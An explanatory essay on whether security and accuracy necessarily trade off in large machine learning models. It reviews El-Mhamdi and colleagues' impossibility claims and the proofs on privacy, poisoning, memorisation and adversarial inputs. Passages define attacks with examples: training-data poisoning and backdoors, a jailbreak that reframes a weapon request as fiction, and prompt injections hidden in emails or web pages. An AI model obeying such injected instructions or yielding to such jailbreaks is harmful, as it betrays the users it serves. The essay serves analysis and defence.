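# Whether security and accuracy trade off in large machine learning models, and why accuracy-driven funding may leave security behind

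## What the claim says and what its terms mean

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by hand. People who want to misuse a model can therefore tamper with the data or craft inputs that training never prepared the model for. Engineers have defences against both, but many of these defences make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Researchers call this a trade-off between security and accuracy, and they disagree about how fundamental it is.

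In September 2022, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues argued in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey) that a very large model cannot be both highly accurate and secure. In their May 2023 revision, they wrote that "as long as accuracy is highly valued and massively funded, then security will fail".

That sentence contains two claims. The accuracy-loss claim is that making a large model secure greatly reduces its accuracy. The funding claim is that developers will not accept this loss, because accuracy is what attracts investment, and so security will go unfunded. Neither implies the other. The accuracy-loss claim could be true in a country where a regulator makes every developer accept the loss, and the funding claim would then be false there. The funding claim could be true without a large loss of accuracy, as long as security has some drawback for developers,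 even just a delay, and customers do not reward it.

### The authors and their demands

Five of the seven authors worked at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi was at École Polytechnique near Paris. Lê Nguyên Hoang represented Tournesol, a non-profit he co-founded that collects people's judgments about which online content deserves a wide audience. He had previously worked on AI security at EPFL, according to Polytechnique Insights.

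El-Mhamdi was also a research scientist at Google, according to Polytechnique Insights' *El Mahdi El Mhamdi*, and the authors report that Google's approval system stalled the paper for a long time. Bjarnason (2023) went further, writing in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that the authors, then at Google, "apparently" had to tone down the first version. This account is second-hand, and the paper mentions a Google post for only one of them. The wording did harden, from security and privacy being "arguably in great danger" in the 2022 text to "security will fail" in the revision. But ChatGPT came out between the two versions, and that alone might have sharpened the authors' tone.

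Others stated the claim even more strongly. An essay that Schneier (2023) shared that same month in *On the Poisoning of LLMs* credits El-Mhamdi with the view that filtering attacks out of training data is "mathematically impossible". The paper's abstract makes the more tentative claim that known features of large models "suggest" that high accuracy and security are incompatible, "given the current understanding".

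The paper made sweeping demands. It asked regulators to presume that large models break the law, such as data protection law, until an independent agency certifies them for sale, as agencies already do for aircraft and medicines. The burden of proof would fall on the developer. The paper also called for a moratorium on the large-scale development, deployment and commercialisation of such models, whether public or private. To address the funding problem, it asked scientists to give security research more weight when they review papers, hire colleagues and judge grant proposals.

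### Models, parameters and loss

The models at issue are neural networks, which *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes as sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. An input, such as a typed question, goes through the first layer, the result goes through the next, and so on until an output appears. Training starts from naïve, often random, values and adjusts them repeatedly so that the outputs fit the training data better. A language model trained this way learns, for example, that "years" is the likely next word after "four score and seven". Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it holds a conversation or declines certain requests.

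The loss is the quantity that training pushes down: a single number, large when the outputs miss and small when they match. If θ stands for all the parameters and D₁ to D_N for the data that N different people supplied, the total loss is

L(θ) = L₁(θ, D₁) + … + L_N(θ, D_N) + R(θ)

where R is a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. Each adjustment of θ therefore averages the directions in which N people's data push it. Everyone whose text goes in has a small say in the result and may leave a trace in it. A liar can exploit the say, and a snoop can look for the trace.

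El-Mhamdi and colleagues start from two things that accuracy seems to require, many parameters and a lot of text. Reported language models grew from 213 million parameters in 2017 to 1.6 trillion in early 2021, and accuracy kept rising. English Wikipedia has around 4 billion words, while a billion people typing a page a day would produce about 10¹⁵ in a decade. Developers who want accuracy therefore use text written by people they don't know. Social media conversations made up half of the training data for PaLM, a Google model, and Wikipedia made up 4%. Some of these people lie, and many do not know that they are contributing. Honest contributors also disagree (the authors' example is the greatest tennis player of all time), so a liar is hard to pick out. A developer could use only verified texts, but would then have far less data and, the authors argue, a much worse model. They also use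 theorems on private and poison-resistant averaging to argue that no training method avoids this problem.

### Accuracy and security

Accuracy is how well a model does its task when nobody is attacking it. For an image classifier, it is the share of pictures the model labels correctly. For a language model, it includes benchmark scores, how often the model finishes tasks and how often its statements are true.

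Security is how well a model keeps behaving as intended, and keeps its training data private, when someone is trying to make it fail. El-Mhamdi and colleagues usually write "security and privacy"; here "security" covers both. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a similar contrast between accuracy, or average-case performance, and robustness, or worst-case performance.

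An error is a security failure when an attacker causes it. A chatbot that invents a court case unprompted is inaccurate, but it is insecure if it does so because somebody planted the idea. Rescorla notes a common convention in which "safety" refers to misbehaviour on innocent inputs and "security" to misbehaviour on malicious ones, though the border is blurry because a user may ask for something forbidden without knowing that it is. El-Mhamdi and colleagues used "Security" in their 2022 title and "Safety" in their 2023 title for much the same argument.

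### Five ways to attack a model

Two of the threats concern training data. Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in it. A toothpaste maker might flood web forums with fake praise so that a chatbot later trained on those forums recommends its brand. If the planted behaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular phrase, it is a backdoor. Leakage of training data means that an attacker extracts information from the data through the model. For example, if an old email containing a person's address ends up in the training data, a stranger could get the address by asking the chatbot where that person lives.

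The other three come after training. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that a car's vision system mistakes for speed limit signs, and people whose glasses cause a high-security system to misidentify them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot may refuse to give someone instructions for making a weapon, then provide them when the person asks again for a scene in a novel.

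The attacker in a prompt injection need not be the user, and can hide instructions in text that a model reads while working for someone else. In Rescorla's example, an assistant tries to summarise a user's emails, and one of them causes it to send out the others. In The Tyee's *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026), an expert on search rankings describes a milder, commercial version, in which companies hide prompts telling AI assistants to remember the company as a trusted source. The expert calls this both "recommendation poisoning" and "prompt injection", but only the second name fits the definitions here, because the companies have not touched the training data.

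Some cases fit neither category. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, spent 20 minutes writing a web article that ranked him first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that does not exist. Within a day Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the claim, while Anthropic's Claude was not. Schneier reproduced Germain's account under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but the chatbots had most likely found the page by searching the web, since developers do not retrain them overnight. Germain's account also does not mention any hidden instructions. It was still a security failure, because Germain deliberately got the chatbots to repeat a false claim.

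The list is not complete. Vassilev and colleagues also cover attacks that copy a model or increase its energy use, but these have little to do with the claim.

### Three things a trade-off can mean

Suppose a bank wants a model that recognises fraudulent emails. The bank can spend a million dollars on each of two candidates. It trains Model A in the ordinary way and Model B with a defence that exposes it to attacks during training. Then it scores both out of 100, once on ordinary emails and once on emails that a fraudster has altered to avoid detection. The numbers are invented.

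| | Training budget | Clean score | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (no defence) | $1 million | 92 | 20 |
| Model B (with defence) | $1 million | 85 | 60 |

The defence gained 40 points under attack and lost 7 on ordinary emails. The table is consistent with three explanations for the loss.

It may be a necessary trade-off, meaning that no possible method can score 60 under attack and still score 92 on ordinary emails. It may be a current trade-off, meaning that this defence lowers accuracy but a better one, not yet invented, would not. Or it may be a resource cost. Perhaps generating the practice attacks used most of Model B's budget, leaving less for ordinary training, and with three million dollars the model would have reached both scores.

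The bank can test the last explanation by spending the three million. If Model B then scores 92 and 60, the missing points were a resource cost. If it stays at 86 however much the bank spends, the cause is something other than money. In that case, a new defence that reaches 92 and 60 on the original budget would show that the trade-off was only a current one. Failure to find such a defence would not show that the trade-off is necessary, because the next attempt might succeed. Only a proof that covers every possible method can show that, and it holds only for tasks that meet its assumptions.

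The three-million-dollar test should give Model A the bigger budget too. If Model A's score then rises to 98, Model B is behind again. The bank has regained its old accuracy and added security, but a rival that spends everything on accuracy can still advertise a better score. That advantage may be enough to support the funding claim.

Model B's 60 also depends on how skilled the fraudster was. Vassilev and colleagues warn that new defences often look powerful until someone tries a kind of attack their designers did not foresee. If a smarter fraudster gets Model B down to 20, the bank gave up seven points for nothing, and the table is evidence of a failed defence rather than a trade-off.

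Vassilev and colleagues picture the problem as a region on a graph, with accuracy on one axis and robustness on the other. Every point in the region is a combination that some model could achieve. Along its outer edge, the Pareto front, a model can gain on one axis only by losing on the other; anywhere inside, it could gain on one without losing on the other. A trade-off is necessary only at the edge. Models A and B are two points, which are not enough to show where the edge runs, so a trade-off between them is easily mistaken for a necessary one. The curve in the NIST report is hypothetical, and Vassilev and colleagues allow that some tasks may have a single best point with nothing to trade. They write that it "may not be possible" to maximise accuracy, robustness and the other qualities of a trustworthy system at once. In slides on the same subject, Vassilev makes the stronger claim that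 it is "impossible".

El-Mhamdi and colleagues mean that the trade-off is necessary. They argue that the weaknesses belong to the learning problem itself rather than to current models. But part of their argument is empirical. Their theorems concern training with enormous numbers of parameters on data from strangers who disagree. The claim that high accuracy requires such training is based on models up to the early 2020s, and they present it as an observation that "today's empirical observations strongly suggest". An equally accurate model trained on a modest set of vetted texts would cast doubt on the claim that security reduces accuracy, without contradicting any of the theorems. They lean toward that approach in their own research agenda, where they call for large, secure public datasets and reliable ways to certify the people who supply data.

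### One threat at a time

Strong evidence of a trade-off for one threat is only weak evidence of a trade-off for the other four, because the defences reduce accuracy for different reasons. To prevent leakage, a developer limits how much any one person's data can change the parameters, so the model may lose rare facts that only a few people wrote down. To resist poisoning, the developer gives less weight to contributions that look unusual, including those of honest people with unusual opinions. Defences against adversarial examples can make a model ignore useful fine detail. A chatbot that is stricter about jailbreaks may also refuse harmless questions. An email assistant without permission to send anything cannot be tricked into sending secrets, but it is also less useful. Removing one threat can also leave another in place, since a model trained only on vetted, public text has few secrets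 to leak but may still obey a malicious email.

A defence against one risk can also raise or lower a model's exposure to others, as Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) found in *SoK*, another survey of that type. They conjecture that many of these side effects stem from overfitting and memorisation, in which a model stores particular training examples. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for measuring these effects, gives the example of adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered inputs but can make it leak more about its training data. If the bank's defence works this way, Model B's 60 came with weaker privacy, which the table does not show.

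The word "security" in the 2023 sentence needs the same caution. The theorems about accuracy that El-Mhamdi and colleagues adapt concern leakage and poisoning. For jailbreaks, they give examples, such as simply asking a chatbot to disregard its hidden instructions, and judge that relying on such instructions for protection is "poor engineering". That judgment may well be right, but it is not an impossibility proof.

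## Proofs about private and poison-resistant training

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue in four steps that security and accuracy necessarily trade off. Accurate models have to memorise rare examples, which takes many parameters. Those examples come from strangers, who disagree and sometimes lie. Because training works by averaging, anyone who could train a model securely could also average securely. But mathematicians have proved that secure averaging always involves some error, and that this error can grow with the number of parameters. The averaging proofs are essentially sound, and most of the doubt concerns the steps that connect them to real models.

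### Why accuracy may require memorisation

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) asked why the best image classifiers fit almost all of their training data, including the mistakes. Feldman defined memorisation by comparing two training runs, one with a given example in the data and one without it. For an example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ,

mem(i) = P(model trained with i labels xᵢ as yᵢ) − P(model trained without i labels xᵢ as yᵢ)

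The model has memorised the label if this difference is large, say above 0.5.

Photographs of birds fall into many subgroups, such as one species seen from one angle. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, so in a dataset of n photographs many subgroups appear exactly once. Some of these each make up about 1/n of all bird photographs, so similar birds will turn up again and memorising the label helps the model. Others are too rare for memorising to help. A learner can't tell from a single photograph which kind of subgroup it belongs to, so it has to memorise all the lone examples to benefit from the useful ones.

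Feldman proved that a learner's expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least τ₁ for every example it fails to fit that is the only one of its subgroup in the training data. Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared once. The proof applies when the learner cannot work out the example's label from the rest of the data. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 photographs and 50,000 subgroups, and the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In this example, τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the photographs are the only ones of their subgroup. A learner that does not fit those photographs has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner, which errs about 15% of the time when there are ten classes.

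Feldman's theorem concerns labels, but Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that a learner may also have to store details irrelevant to the task. Suppose each example has 10,000 yes-or-no attributes. Members of a subgroup share the same values on about 100 of them, and the other 9,900 are random. A learner with only one example of the subgroup cannot tell the 100 from the 9,900, so it has to keep a large part of the example to recognise the next member. For a dataset of n examples with d attributes each, every near-optimal learner must store a constant fraction of all nd bits. The model must be at least that big, which supports the claim that accuracy takes many parameters.

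The need to memorise falls quickly as examples of the same kind accumulate. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, found that in the yes-or-no problem each further example of a subgroup cuts the required memorisation to about a quarter of its previous level. In two other problems it falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of examples of one subgroup, and in one of these it almost vanishes once n is somewhat larger than √d. They also give simple learning methods that memorise barely more than the minimum. A model therefore has little need to memorise any one person's sentence about a topic that thousands have written about, but it does need to memorise what only a few people wrote, which is also the text most likely to identify someone.

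These results alone imply that accuracy and privacy must trade off on long-tailed data. A training method with a strong privacy guarantee cannot memorise individual labels, so it loses accuracy on lone examples, the only ones of their kind in the data. Feldman cites experiments from 2017 in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. The theory also explains why the loss falls mostly on small subgroups. Poisoners can exploit the need to memorise, because a near-optimal learner often has to memorise a lone example even when its label is wrong, so whoever writes the only document on a subject has a good chance of determining what an accurate model learns about it.

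How much accuracy is at stake depends on how heavy the tail is. Brown and colleagues assume that subgroups are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language or images, but they expect weaker versions of the result to hold without that assumption. They prove that the model contains the information, but not that an attacker could extract it efficiently. In their experiments on synthetic data, simple attacks did recover lone examples. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first test of Feldman's theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites that study as support for the theory, but says it is unclear how closely settings like those of Brown and colleagues resemble typical datasets.

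### From training to averaging

Training averages directions that come from users' gradients. A user's gradient is a list of d numbers, one per parameter, that records how the user's loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The user's direction is the opposite of this gradient. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point to a textbook case in which learning is just averaging. Suppose user n has a vector xₙ, and the user's loss is the squared distance ‖θ − xₙ‖² between that vector and the parameters θ (double bars stand for length). The θ with the lowest total loss is the average of the xₙ, so a method that could secure every learning problem would have to secure averaging too.

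In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) had already proved the broader result that when computers learn together, each from its own data, learning is equivalent to a form of averaging. Impossibility results for averaging therefore also apply to such learning.

Therefore, no general-purpose method of secure learning can beat the limits on secure averaging. But training one language model on one body of text doesn't require a general-purpose method, and it may be easier than the hardest averaging problem. The paper describes the training of large models only as "unlikely to be easier" than averaging, which leaves this possibility open.

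The averaging theorems let an attacker submit any vector, but somebody who poisons a web forum can submit only text. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in systems that give each user a personalised model, suitable false data can do the same damage as any false gradient. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that the proof assumes a convex loss, which has a single valley for training to descend into. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2024) tests the same idea on them experimentally, working backwards from harmful gradients to data points that would produce them. In a worst-case scenario, poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced a network to random guessing.

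### The error that privacy requires

Differential privacy is a guarantee that removing one person's data would barely change the trained model. Applied to averaging, a method M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every list x of users' vectors, every user n and every set X of possible outputs,

P(M(x) ∈ X) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x without n) ∈ X) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one user's participation can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

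El-Mhamdi and colleagues adapt a theorem from Kattis and Nikolov (2016), in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width*. For any such method there is some list x on which

E‖M(x) − x̄‖² ≥ c · s · dΔ² / (N² (log 2d)⁴)

Here x̄ is the true average of the N users' vectors. Each vector has d entries and a length of at most Δ. E averages over the method's random noise, c is a constant, and s is a privacy factor that rises as ε and δ shrink.

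Removing one user can move the average by roughly Δ/N. To hide that change, the method has to randomize its output by about the same amount in each of the d directions, because the user's vector could have pointed in any of them. The squared errors add up across directions to give the main term, d(Δ/N)².

If each entry of a vector is around 1 in size, the vector's length is about √d. Setting Δ to √d makes the bound d²/N², leaving out the privacy factor and the logarithms. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that accuracy requires far more users than parameters, which for a model with trillions of parameters would mean more users than there are people.

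Kattis and Nikolov sharpen the bound and limit how large it can be. In their version the privacy factor is σ², where σ = (½√ε + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/ε, and the logarithms disappear when users' vectors can lie anywhere within the radius Δ. Adding plain random noise then achieves the bound up to a constant factor, so no private method can do much better. They also note that a method that ignores the data and always outputs zero is perfectly private, and its error never exceeds Δ. A valid lower bound on the error therefore can't exceed Δ either, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues' version omits this limit.

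The dependence on d also weakens if gradients lie mostly in a few directions. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) formalises this by bounding, for each k, the length of the part of the gradient outside the best k directions. If that bound drops quickly as k grows, the error depends on the few important directions rather than on all d parameters. The proof is for convex losses, so it does not cover neural networks either.

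Developers can also choose a weaker guarantee, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn against mistaking it for the one in the theorem. Some methods protect each data point rather than each person. With ε = 3 per data point, the naive guarantee for a secret repeated in five emails is only a factor of e¹⁵, or over three million. Other methods make only the fine-tuning private and leave the original training data exposed. Google has since trained a whole language model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy, but its guarantee protects passages of text rather than people. Even a guarantee for each person is incomplete, because parents may discuss a child's illness in their own emails, which stay in the training data when the child's data is removed.

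### The error that liars can force

For poisoning, suppose that f of the N users lie, where f is less than half of N, and that the developer does not know which ones. Let x̄_H be the average vector of the N − f honest users. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that no method M can guarantee, for every possible list of vectors and every possible group of liars, that

‖M(x) − x̄_H‖² ≤ f²Δ² / (2(N − f)²)

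The proof compares two scenarios that look identical to the developer. In both, N − f users send −Δu and the remaining f users send +Δu, where u is any vector of length 1.

Perhaps the f users in the minority are the liars. Then everyone honest sent −Δu, and the honest average is −Δu.

But the minority may be honest people with unusual data, and the liars may be f of the users who sent −Δu. The honest users are then the N − 2f others who sent −Δu and the f who sent +Δu. Their average is −Δu + (2f/(N − f))Δu.

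These two averages are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart. The method receives the same vectors in both scenarios, so it gives the same answer. At best that answer lies halfway between the two averages, fΔ/(N − f) from each. The squared error is therefore f²Δ²/(N − f)² or more in at least one scenario, and this lower bound is twice the amount in the theorem.

More computing power or cleverer filtering does not help, because the data does not contain the information needed to tell the scenarios apart. This formalizes the observation that it is hard to tell a liar from an honest person with an unusual opinion.

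El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example in which one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has 10¹² parameters. They again take Δ = √d, which is 10⁶. The ratio f/(N − f) is about 1/1,000, so the squared error is about (10⁶/1,000)² = 10⁶, which means the estimated average can be about 1,000 away from the true one.

### How much an error of 1,000 matters

The vectors in this example are up to a million long, so an error of 1,000 is only a thousandth of the radius Δ. The error divided by Δ is f/(N − f), the ratio of liars to honest users, regardless of how many parameters the model has. Dimension matters in the poisoning example only because Δ is assumed to grow like √d. The developer can come close to the theoretical limit simply by shortening every vector longer than Δ to length Δ and taking the plain average. The liars can then shift the result by at most 2fΔ/N, or 0.2% of Δ.

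Dimension does not cancel in the privacy bound, but the relative error can still be small. With a billion users, 10¹² parameters, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, Kattis and Nikolov's σ is about 7. The error in a single average is then about 7,000, or 0.7% of Δ, up to a constant. Training takes many averages, and each reveals a little more about the data, so each needs more noise to keep the same overall guarantee.

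The absolute size matters when a task requires a fixed precision. In a linear model with independent, standardised inputs, the squared distance between the learned and the true parameters equals the extra squared error in the predictions. If the parameters were off by 1,000, predictions would typically be off by 1,000 too. An error that large would ruin a weather forecast but hardly affect an estimate of a country's population.

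For a gradient, it is more useful to compare the error with the length of the honest average, which may be far smaller than Δ because honest users pull the parameters in different directions and much of this cancels out. If the honest average is only 0.05% of Δ long, an error of 0.1% of Δ is twice as long, and the liars can reverse the direction of training. This becomes easier as training goes on, because the honest average shrinks towards zero as the model approaches its best fit. Even a small share of liars can therefore affect where training stops.

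How far poisoning moves a model's parameters does not by itself show how much worse the model predicts. Swapping two units in a neural network, for instance, can change its parameters without changing its predictions. Developers also routinely round parameters to save memory, which shifts nearly all of them slightly, often with little loss of accuracy. An attacker's shift is more dangerous because the attacker chooses its direction, as the experiment by Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi illustrates. Hoang, who contributed to the earlier theory, concedes in *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) that it left unclear whether a large poisoned model ends up worse than a smaller one would. A more direct test is to train a poisoned and a clean model in the same way and compare them on clean data, as *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) does for language models at various rates of poisoning.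 The relationship it measures between poisoning rate and performance changes with model size and over the course of training, so a single constant cannot describe it.

Both bounds also describe worst cases. The poisoning proof places users at just two points, as far apart as its assumptions allow, and real users may not be distributed that way. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), three of whom also co-wrote the impossibility paper, call established lower bounds for differing users "essentially vacuous" and a poor match for experiments. They attribute this to the usual model of differences between users, which does not cover even ordinary least-squares regression. Their replacement brings theory closer to experiment, but it still implies a minimum error for every method and shows that training can break down when fewer than half of the participants lie.

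### When users agree or developers vet them

The poisoning bound relies on honest users' vectors being far apart. If they were all close together, the developer could discard any vector far from the rest, and dishonest users could do little damage. El-Mhamdi and colleagues grant that learning can then be secure, provided that most users are honest and each supplies enough data from the same distribution. Privacy is also easier to protect, since removing one of many similar users changes little.

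They deny that language is like this. People differ in more than their opinions, since each completes "my name is" differently and software can often identify an author from style alone. Even people with identical habits can look different if each supplies little text. For a model with d parameters, m data points per user and random variation of size v in each gradient entry, a user's estimated gradient typically misses that user's true one by about v√(d/m), which is large when d is much larger than m. The argument that people differ is good for opinions and names but weaker for grammar, arithmetic or the boiling point of water, on which most honest writers agree. The theorem does not distinguish between these two kinds of content.

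Vetting sources helps with poisoning by reducing f. El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose certifying contributors. Facebook removed six billion fake accounts in 2019, so even checking only that each account belonged to a different person would remove many liars. If no liars remained, the poisoning bound would be zero. The privacy bound would stay the same unless the vetted text was already public, because honest people have secrets too. Vetting also can't stop honest people from writing things that a model should not repeat.

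A developer can also limit how much users influence the model. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves such a limit for a method that adjusts a trained language model through rounds of user preferences. If s users take part and at most m preferences per round are false, the probability that the false preferences change the final model at all is at most (2m + 1)b/√(2πs), where b is the number of rounds. With 100 rounds and one false preference per round, this bound is about 12% for a million users and about 1.2% for 100 million. The guarantee gets stronger as users join only if the number of false preferences per round grows more slowly than √s, so it gets weaker if a fixed share of users lie. It also covers only this late stage, not the earlier training on text written by strangers.

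### Hoang's theorem

Hoang gives a result about the trained model itself, rather than the error in an average, for linear and logistic regression. Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of D features, and logistic regression turns such a sum into the probability that the answer is yes. The training data contain H honest examples and P poisoned ones. Without a defence, a single poisoned example can make either model converge to any parameters the attacker chooses, because one extreme gradient can outweigh all the others.

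Hoang therefore considers two standard defences. The clipped mean shortens every gradient above a set length before averaging. The geometric median replaces the average with the point that has the smallest total distance to all the gradients, so an outlier cannot drag it far away. Both prevent a minority of attackers from setting the combined gradient to whatever they like. Hoang proves that the attackers can still choose the model if

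D ≥ 169 H²/P²

The theorem applies when the honest feature vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, D is at least 1,024, and H is at least 6,272 D ln D. Then for any target model, with probability at least 1 − 2/D, there are P poisoned examples that make the target a stationary point, where the defended gradient is zero. Training that reaches the target therefore stays there. The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches the target from any starting point, so "choose the model" is slightly too strong.

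This happens because two random directions in a million dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, whereas two in a plane often partly align. An honest example's gradient lies along its own random feature vector, so only about 1/√D of it points in any useful direction. The rest is sideways and cancels out across examples. An attacker can aim every poisoned example in the same direction, so each one has about as much effect as √D honest ones, and the attackers win once P√D exceeds H.

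If every honest gradient has length 1, Hoang shows that their average is at most 12/√D long. Allowing for chance variation raises the 12 to 13, so the sum of H honest gradients is at most 13H/√D long, and P poisoned ones can cancel it if 13H/√D ≤ P. Rearranging and squaring gives D ≥ 169(H/P)², which is the source of the 169. The bound also answers the earlier question about relative size, at least for these models. With 10¹² parameters, the honest average is at most 0.0012% of the maximum length, so an error of 0.1% would easily overwhelm it.

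The attack on linear regression is easy to carry out against the geometric median. The attackers draw feature vectors from the same distribution as everyone else, so their inputs look normal, and they label them as the target model would. Once training reaches the target, the poisoned examples fit exactly and their gradients are zero. This holds the median at zero as long as the honest gradients' combined pull is no greater than P.

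With 100 honest examples for every poisoned one, the threshold is 169 × 100², or about 1.7 million parameters. With 1,000 honest examples for every poisoned one, it is about 170 million, and with 100,000 it is about 1.7 trillion. Hoang concludes that linear models with millions of parameters are highly insecure if they train on text from the web. However, the theorem also requires a lot of data. At 1.7 million parameters, it requires about 150 billion honest examples and 1.5 billion poisoned ones.

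### Experiments with different model sizes

Hoang's experiments suggest that the trouble starts much earlier. The synthetic experiments used 5,000 honest examples with up to 5,000 features for linear regression and 1,000 for logistic regression, with the most informative features first. Hoang trained models on only the first d features and varied d. The defences differed from those in the theorem. One took the median of each gradient entry separately, and the other, the trimmed mean, discarded each entry's most extreme values before averaging.

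The error curves were U-shaped. Adding features at first made the poisoned models more accurate, because the features carried real information. Past a certain point, adding more made the models less accurate, and eventually worse than a model with all its parameters at zero. Two poisoned examples among 5,002 seriously damaged linear regression with the trimmed mean. The best model size shrank as the amount of poison grew. Poison explains only part of the rise in error, though, because logistic regression overfitted even without it.

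Hoang found the same pattern on MNIST and FashionMNIST, which each have 60,000 training images, of handwritten digits and clothing respectively. The classifier passed each image through d random features and trained a linear model on top. Poison never exceeded 1%, and one setting had one poisoned gradient in each batch of 1,000. Large models did very badly. But the attackers in these experiments submitted false gradients directly. A real poisoner would have to submit pictures, and not every gradient corresponds to a possible picture.

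The curves suggest that developers should choose a smaller model when some of the data may be poisoned. Hoang proposes a limit in the billions of parameters for highly adversarial uses such as language processing and content recommendation. This advice is specific to poisoning, as some proofs about inputs altered after training favour larger models. Developers might also be able to keep the larger model and group the data by source, so that each source submits one combined gradient. Hoang conjectures that this raises the threshold roughly in proportion to the number of examples per honest source, but has no proof.

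### Neural networks

Hoang calls the results "far from conclusive". They cover only two defences, and another might not fail in the same way. They also don't settle the question for neural networks. Hoang argues informally that a classifier with K possible answers might become open to manipulation when D exceeds roughly K·H²/P². For a language model, K is perhaps 100,000, the number of word fragments it chooses among at each step. If the constant stayed at 169, which nobody has shown, the threshold at one poisoned example per 100 honest ones would rise from 1.7 million parameters to 170 billion.

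Hoang expects the real threshold to be higher still, because gradients in a neural network do not point in all directions equally. If they lie mostly in a few directions, clean examples reinforce one another and have a better chance of outweighing the poisoned ones. But most attackers don't need full control of a model. In a 2025 experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of several sizes.

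*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) gets closer to neural networks by studying kernel ridge regression, which makes predictions by comparing a new input with every training example. Granziol uses it as an exact model of very wide networks. The paper studies a defence that penalises a model if its loss changes sharply when the input changes slightly, which weakens the effect of a planted trigger. Granziol proves that strengthening the penalty always reduces the model's capacity to fit data and increases its error on the training set. A detector that looks for such sharp changes also misses some poisons, because an attack can succeed while causing almost none.

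This proof covers only one defence, so another might avoid worsening the fit to the training data. A worse fit also does not necessarily mean worse predictions, especially if some of the data are poisoned. But when Granziol tested the defence on a 110-layer network that classified small colour photographs, stronger penalties lowered both the attack success rate and the accuracy on new images. Training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the photographs made the defence considerably more effective, though it did not stop the attack on its own.

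## Proofs about inputs altered after training

An attacker who cannot change the training data can still alter the inputs to a trained model. Most proofs about such attacks concern classifiers and assume the attacker can change each number in an input, such as the brightness of a pixel, by at most a fixed amount r. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs it gets right no matter which allowed change the attacker makes. The proofs reach different conclusions about whether the two conflict, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about the data.

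### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the class with probability p, say 95%, and otherwise has the opposite sign. Each weak feature is random noise with standard deviation 1, shifted towards the class by a small amount η.

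Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a shift of 0.03 moves its mean three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time. The strong feature alone would get only 95%, so the most accurate classifier relies on the weak features.

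An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The change is tiny compared with the noise and far too small to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that if r is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

pδ / (1 − p)

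The proof relies on the altered weak features looking exactly like those of the other class. On some inputs, the strong feature points to one class and the weak features to the other. Without an attack, these conflicts make up a share 1 − p of all inputs, and the weak features are right. Under attack, they make up a share p, and the strong feature is right. A classifier that follows the strong feature in a fraction q of conflicts gets (1 − p)q of the clean inputs wrong, so q can be at most δ/(1 − p). Under attack, it gets pq of the inputs right, which is at most pδ/(1 − p). It could also gain accuracy under attack by contradicting both kinds of feature when they agree, but for the same loss of clean accuracy, it would gain less than by following the strong feature in conflicts.

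With p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

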